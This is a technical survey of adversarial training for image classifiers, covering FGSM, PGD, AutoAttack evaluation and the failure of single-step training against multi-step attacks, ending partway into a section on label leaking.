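# Adversarial Training from Scratch: Its Cost, and How FGSM Training Compares with Later Methods

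## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a neural network resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs by training it on inputs that contain such changes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, where the changes can be too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the first version fast enough for routine use. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes each altered image with a single gradient computation. Networks trained this way proved weak against attacks that search longer for a harmful change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore used a longer search at every training step, which takes several times as much computation. Much of the later work tries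 to match the robustness of the longer search with close to the computation of the single step. Whether a method succeeds depends heavily on how robustness is measured, and many published measurements have overestimated it.

### Classifiers, gradients and datasets

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values of an image, $x$, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

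Ordinary training runs a batch of images forward through the network, computes the loss, and then works backward through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction opposite the gradient to reduce the loss.

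The backward run can also continue down to the input. The result, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value were increased separately while the weights stayed fixed. An attacker uses this gradient to raise the loss, just as training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower it. Computing either gradient requires one forward and one backward run of the batch. Together these are called a gradient pass, which is a convenient unit of computation.

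Five collections of labelled images recur in this work:

- MNIST: 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10: 32×32 colour images in ten classes such as frog and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as Krizhevsky sets out in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and the same number of images, but 100 classes, so only 500 training images for each.
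- Tiny-ImageNet: a shrunken subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and about 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels, according to galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet*.
- ImageNet: 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, by the count in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

### The first adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked an image and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $l$ to $x + r$. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they minimised

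$$c\,|r| + L(\theta, x + r, l) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x + r \text{ in } [0, 1].$$

The first term keeps the change small and the second moves the prediction towards the wrong label. The minimisation used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many gradient evaluations, and had to be repeated for different values of $c$ to find one that worked.

Adversarial changes caused errors on every image tried, for every network studied. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

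Some of the examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. One network misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for the other, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the adversarial changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate on the adversarial examples rose to 43%. So the weakness is not just an accident of one training run, though transfer was modest at the original size.

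Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, replaced parts of it continually, and mixed it into the MNIST training data. A small network's test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout (two standard ways to limit overfitting). The error fell only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the perturbed outputs. It was measured on unchanged digits, so the improvement is little evidence of robustness. The method was slow because every example needed its own L-BFGS search and the weights kept changing during training. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that this slow inner optimisation had made the approach impractical at the time.

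### The budget and the attacker

In most later work, the attacker seeks the most harmful change within a fixed size limit, rather than the smallest change that fools the network. This limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. The usual measure of the size of a change $\delta$ is the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker must therefore keep $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

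The commonest budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move at once, and much of the attacker's power comes from that. (Some papers write the same budget as 8, or as roughly 0.031.)

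Here, an adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ within the budget that the network misclassifies even though it classifies $x$ correctly. This definition assumes that no permitted change alters what the picture really shows, which holds only for small budgets. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack used in that paper must have been weak. A budget can also limit other measures of the change, such as its Euclidean length. Resistance to small pixel changes is only part of robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call it necessary but not sufficient in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard.

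The strength of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute $\nabla_x L$. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and must either query the network many times or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly. Against a seven-step attack at 8/255 that used the network's own gradients, accuracy was 50.0%. It was 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on unchanged images. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that black-box access is the more realistic assumption for most attackers. White-box attacks are still the way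 to estimate the worst case, and robust accuracy on the usual leaderboards assumes a white-box attacker.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues wrote down the robust counterpart, which minimises the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

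Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation, in brackets, is an attack: it holds the weights fixed and finds the worst permitted change to one image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to make those worst-case losses small. The paper traces this form to Abraham Wald's statistical work in the 1940s, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their own training as minimising a worst-case error.

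The formula is attractive because, if the largest loss within the budget is small enough for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the highest. Training methods therefore approximate the inner maximisation, and much of the difference in their computation comes from how many gradient passes they use to do so. FGSM uses one. It treats the loss as linear and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

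### The PGD attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Strictly speaking it is an ascent, since the attacker wants the loss to rise. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right) \right).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that has left the budget around the original image or the valid brightness range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, which leaves three steps for it to move back if the gradient changes sign.

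The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the image itself. Different starting points can lead to different peaks, so an attacker can also run the whole procedure several times. These runs are called restarts, and the attack succeeds if any of them does.

Measured accuracy falls as the attack searches more, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack and budget are given with it. With a budget of 0.3, the MNIST network in the same paper kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 PGD steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts, which takes 2,000 gradient computations per image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

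Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own networks, but often not for other people's.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly, and it can be computed exactly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

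Suppose an attack fools a network on 500 of 1,000 test images. Those 500 failures are certain, because anyone can inspect the adversarial examples. A better attack might also succeed on some of the other 500 images, so the measured 50% is an upper bound on true robustness. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no harmful change exists for particular images, but this bound is often far below the true robustness.

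A loose upper bound on robust accuracy makes a bad defence look better than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons PGD can produce one. First, PGD's step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck at a mediocre loss. Second, the cross-entropy loss is sensitive to the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves the predictions unchanged but brings $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the harmful changes still exist, which is a simple case of gradient masking.

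Their answer to the step size was Auto-PGD. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point found. To deal with scale they proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

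Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a particular wrong class, run for each of nine wrong classes.
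3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because a single attack can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in the paper's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD but 0.00% under the DLR version.

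Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without randomised components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small correction for this set of networks.

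AutoAttack became the common test partly because of this record and partly because it is convenient. A widely used checklist from 2019 included trying diverse attacks and checking that each had converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to the fact that it does these things automatically with fixed settings. The fixed settings also mean that a defence's inventors no longer choose how hard to attack their own work. Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack for the RobustBench leaderboard, with budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255.

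AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure dropped to 7.40%. They then added a warning for cases where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beats the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, since that suggests the gradients are misleading. RobustBench also excludes networks whose input gradients are generally zero, whose outputs are random, or which run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

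The choice of test can change how a training method that uses less compute ranks against others. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with more than twenty methods and tested each with both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Training with multi-step PGD scored 46.31% under the PGD test and 44.33% under AutoAttack. ELLE, a faster method that penalises curvature in the loss, scored slightly higher under PGD, at 47.19%, but averaged only 32.46% under AutoAttack. Its three AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so one run had probably lost nearly all its robustness, which the PGD test alone would have largely hidden.

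## The original recipe: training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search with a formula that needs one gradient. They based it on their explanation for adversarial examples, which is that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. A linear function of thousands of pixels can change a lot when each pixel value changes slightly in the right direction.

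### From a linear score to the gradient sign

Take a model that computes a single score, $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $b$ is a constant. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of $w_i \delta_i$ over all the pixels. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. Pixel $i$ can raise the score by at most $\epsilon |w_i|$, and it does so when $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The largest possible shift is therefore

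$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1.$$

Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, every weight has size 0.01, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each pixel value can shift the score by 0.0003, so all of them together shift it by 0.96 when the signs of the changes are aligned with the weights. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical shift would be $0.0314 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. Every pixel value moves as far in both cases, but the aligned change has about 55 times the effect. This is why random noise is so much less harmful than an adversarial change of the same size.

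Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out that this holds only if the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, which they usually don't. Standard initialisation gives a unit smaller weights when it has more inputs, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the weights in the example would be 7 times smaller. The worst shift would then rise from 0.96 to about 6.7, rather than to 47, while the typical random shift would stay at 0.017. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for most common architectures at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted after training,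 though strong regularisation weakened it.

A deep network's loss is not linear in the pixels, but for a small enough change it is close to its straight-line approximation:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The gradient now plays the part that $w$ played before, and the same argument gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

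Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. A pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient, because under this budget changing any pixel by less gains nothing.

### How linear are real networks?

The formula could still fail in practice if networks curved sharply within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues expected them not to, since designers choose nearly linear components such as rectified linear units because they are easy to train. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, in images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%.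 (A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.)

They also moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores followed clearly straight segments, and the predictions stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions, rather than the isolated pockets that a very irregular function would produce.

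The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights, and so be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by making adversarial examples on a maxout network and giving them to two simpler models. When the maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the rate was 54.3%. These results support the linear account, though the account leaves a good part of transfer unexplained.

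Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed how far linearity explains adversarial examples. The 2014 paper had trained a logistic regression model, which is linear, to tell threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of unchanged digits and 99% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of model, but set its initial weights to the average three minus the average seven and added a penalty on the squared weights. Their model misclassified 4% of unchanged digits and 59% of examples under the same attack. So linearity in many dimensions is enough to make adversarial examples possible, but how much damage they do depends on which weights the model learns.

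### The exact case: logistic regression

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the model's probability for class $1$ be $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss on one image is $\zeta(-m)$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is the softplus function. Softplus is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$.

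The loss always falls as the margin rises, so the attacker only has to make the margin as small as possible. The margin is linear in the pixels, and the worst change is $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers it by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. Training on the worst case therefore minimises the average of

$$\zeta\left(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - m\right).$$

The formula printed in the 2014 paper differs slightly. Galloway and colleagues noticed that it leaves the label out of the perturbation, so the intended attack lowers the loss for images labelled $-1$.

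This objective resembles L1 regularisation, a standard technique that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and minimises $\zeta(-m) + \lambda \|w\|_1$. Both objectives push the weights towards zero, but L1 regularisation applies the same pressure, $\lambda$, for every image. In the adversarial objective, the penalty is inside the softplus function, so its pressure for an image is $\epsilon$ multiplied by $1/(1 + e^{m - \epsilon\|w\|_1})$. With $\epsilon \|w\|_1 = 0.96$, as in the earlier example, the multiplier is about 0.006 for an image with a margin of 6, so the penalty has almost no effect. The multiplier is 0.5 at a margin of 0.96 and 0.98 at a margin of $-3$.

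Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since the penalty fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a large margin. They also noted that L1 regularisation is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. In their maxout experiments, adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients did not improve test error.

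The penalty fades only if the margins grow larger than $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, and Galloway and colleagues found that at a budget of 0.25 they often did not. Early in training most images have small margins, so the penalty acts at nearly full strength and shrinks the weights. This shrinks the margins too, which keeps the penalty active. Their logistic model still reached about 96% accuracy on unchanged digits and 71% under FGSM, but it failed to train at a budget of 0.5. Changing about 20 well-chosen pixels by a large amount also cut its accuracy to chance, while a model with no defence held up well against that attack. Galloway and colleagues preferred an ordinary weight penalty for this reason.

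Later theoretical work studies the linear case on its own. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) applies the same kind of reduction to linear regression, which makes the training problem convex. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) describes adversarial training as an alternative to the Lasso, the usual form of linear regression with an L1 penalty.

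### The training objective

For deep networks no exact formula exists, so Goodfellow and colleagues put the FGSM example straight into the loss and kept the clean image beside it:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha) L\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right).$$

They set $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives the two losses equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. One training step runs as follows:

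1. Run a batch of clean images forward through the current network, compute the loss, and run backward to the pixels to get $\nabla_x L$.
2. Add $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive gradient and subtract $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images and on the altered images, with the same correct labels for both, and average the two.
4. Run backward from this average to the weights and update them.
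5. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Because of the last step, an image gets a new perturbation each time training returns to it, computed from the current weights. With a fixed set of adversarial examples, the network could learn to classify those examples correctly but still misclassify new ones.

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant. Changing the weights would also change the perturbation, but gradient descent cannot account for this because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations with useful derivatives, such as small rotations and steps along the scaled gradient. These reduced test error less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

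They also tried perturbing the hidden layers, which had given Szegedy and colleagues their best results. Networks whose hidden values have no upper limit learned to make those values very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Perturbing only the input usually worked better for these networks.

For small budgets, the straight-line approximation shows what the objective does to a deep network. The adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss plus $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Averaging it with the clean loss gives

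$$\tilde{L} \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \|\nabla_x L\|_1.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples approximately penalises the size of the loss gradient at each clean image. This penalty discourages a steep loss at that image but doesn't directly limit how the loss curves further away.

Many later papers drop the loss on clean inputs from the objective. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) trained only on perturbed inputs and wrote training as a min-max problem, two years before Mądry and colleagues. For logistic regression with a limit on how much each pixel can change, their objective reduces to the formula in the 2014 paper. They noted that the 2014 paper had discussed the min-max view mainly for its regularising effect, whereas they wanted robustness.

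### Results on MNIST

Adversarial training may regularise a network, reducing its errors on new, unchanged images, or defend it, reducing its errors under attack. The 2014 paper reported both effects and highlighted the first in its abstract.

A maxout network trained with dropout had a test error of 0.94% on a version of MNIST in which the network cannot use the layout of the pixels. Adding FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to the training lowered the error to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images, about as large as the sampling error in either figure, so this result alone is weak evidence that FGSM training reduces test error.

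Goodfellow and colleagues then noticed that the network still made errors on the adversarial versions of its own training images, a sign that it was too small for the harder task. They widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Training is usually stopped based on the error on held-out clean images, but that error had gone almost flat while the error on held-out adversarial images was still changing, so they used the adversarial error instead to choose the length of training. They then retrained on all 60,000 images. Four of five runs had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%.

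Without adversarial training, the wider network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% means about 36 fewer misclassified images, and the five runs agreed closely. This makes the drop much better evidence of regularisation than the first comparison, although the new stopping rule may have contributed to it too. The 0.782% error was the best reported for this version of MNIST, but it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method that used no adversarial examples.

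The effect on errors under attack was far larger. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Two control experiments replaced the FGSM perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size. A network trained on images with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples. With noise drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, the error was 90.4%. Both are similar to the 89.4% error after ordinary training, as expected from the linear case. A random perturbation is almost never close to the harmful direction, and it often lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search for the hard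 cases among the noisy versions of an image.

They also exchanged adversarial examples between the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one:

| Network used to make the examples | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The trained network resisted both sets far better. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the other network and 17.9% of those made from its own gradients. But an attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who works from a different network. The gap is small, but it means that FGSM was not finding the worst changes to the trained network, so 17.9% understates its true error within the budget. The defensive claim rested on FGSM alone, which had also supplied the training examples.

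### The first ImageNet version

MNIST is small and easy, and the recipe needed changes before it worked on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to Inception v3, a large convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch.

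Each batch had 32 images. They replaced 16 with adversarial versions and left the other 16 clean, so within a batch each image appeared in one form only. The 2014 objective had used both forms of every image. They also gave each adversarial image a weight of 0.3 relative to a clean one:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{16 + 0.3 \times 16} \left( \sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x, y) + 0.3 \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) \right).$$

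The adversarial half of the batch therefore carries 23% of the weight (4.8 of 20.8 units), compared with 50% in the MNIST experiments. The number of images replaced also affected accuracy. With 4 replaced, clean accuracy was 78.3%, and accuracy on one-step adversarial images at a budget of 16/255 was 65.8%. With 16 replaced, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. Replacing all 32 lowered clean accuracy to 76.3% and raised adversarial accuracy by only 0.4 points.

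Kurakin and colleagues also changed how they set the budget $\epsilon$. When they kept it fixed, the network became robust only to perturbations of that exact size. They therefore drew a new $\epsilon$ for each training image from the positive half of a bell curve, with a scale of 8 brightness levels and a cut-off at 16, so small perturbations were the most common. The same problem still occurs, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) call it epsilon overfitting in *SORA*. They trained a network by FGSM at a fixed 8/255 and found that its accuracy under FGSM stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a much smaller perturbation.

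They also changed the direction of the step. FGSM moves an image away from its correct label. The least-likely-class step instead moves it towards the class $y_{\mathrm{LL}}$ to which the network currently gives the lowest probability:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{LL}})\right).$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen class. This step never uses the correct label, which avoids label leaking, a fault where the perturbation reveals the correct label. It also lowered clean accuracy less than FGSM did. After 90,000 iterations, clean accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training, 76.3% with the least-likely-class step and 74.9% with FGSM. Training on random noise again failed to help, and accuracy under FGSM was slightly lower than with no defence.

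Training ran on 50 machines, each with a batch of 32, so every iteration used 1,600 images. Accuracy peaked at around 130,000 to 150,000 iterations. Most runs stopped near 150,000, after about 240 million images, or nearly 190 passes through the ImageNet training set. The first 10,000 iterations used only clean images, mainly so that many experiments could share the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial examples for longer, up to 40,000 iterations, lowered accuracy against large perturbations by as much as 4 points.

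The main results give the share of validation images whose top prediction was correct. The attack was the least-likely-class step, with budgets measured in brightness levels out of 255. The deeper network has two extra blocks of layers.

| Network and training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
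| Inception v3, adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper network, ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network, adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on one-step examples from about 30% to about 74% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The deeper network lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy, and after adversarial training it was slightly more accurate than Inception v3 at every budget. In a separate experiment, Kurakin and colleagues varied layer width and found that wider adversarially trained networks resisted one-step attacks better. Both results fit the 2014 paper's view that a network needs spare capacity to learn to resist attacks.

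Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, although it had improved it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser in both cases. On MNIST, where overfitting is the main problem, a regulariser lowers test error. Large ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so further regularisation could reduce their accuracy. The researchers recommended adversarial training for networks that overfit or need protection from attack.

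Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) later raised clean accuracy on ImageNet as well, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They suspected that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, and that a shared batch normalisation layer represents neither well. So they gave adversarial images separate normalisation layers during training and used only the clean images' layers at test time. With multi-step adversarial examples and small budgets of 1 to 4 levels, this raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points, which fits the idea that the method helps by reducing overfitting.

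These gains come from methods designed for clean accuracy. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) wrote that some defences do regularise, but that the strongest ones tend to lower accuracy on clean images. Higher accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't show that a network can withstand an attack.

The robust accuracies in the ImageNet table are also not fully reliable. Every change allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at a budget of 8, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Yet the adversarially trained Inception v3 scored 73.5% at a budget of 2 and 74.5% at a budget of 8. The single-step attack was missing harmful changes within the larger budget, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the network's robustness did not extend to attacks that take several steps.

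## Why networks trained on one-step examples fail against stronger attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples. It classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Accuracy fell to 3.0% under a ten-step attack, which moved every pixel by one level per step to make the network's least likely class more probable. A network with no adversarial training scored 1.8%, so adversarial training gave almost no protection against this attack.

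| Attack | Training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step FGSM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Multi-step FGSM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

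Under the multi-step version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget.

Researchers use three terms for what goes wrong, and sometimes use one where another would fit better:

- Label leaking is a fault in the perturbation. It reveals the correct label, so a network can score well under attack by recognising the perturbation.
- Gradient masking is a state of the network. Its gradients mislead the attack, although harmful changes still exist.
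- Catastrophic overfitting is an event during single-step training. The network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the training attack.

Gradient masking can occur without label leaking, and catastrophic overfitting usually leaves a network with masked gradients.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation depends on the label. For logistic regression, the perturbation is $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is one pattern for every image labelled $1$ and the reverse for every image labelled $-1$. This doesn't help a linear model, because the pattern moves the model's score toward the wrong label, but a deeper network could learn to detect the pattern and infer the correct label.

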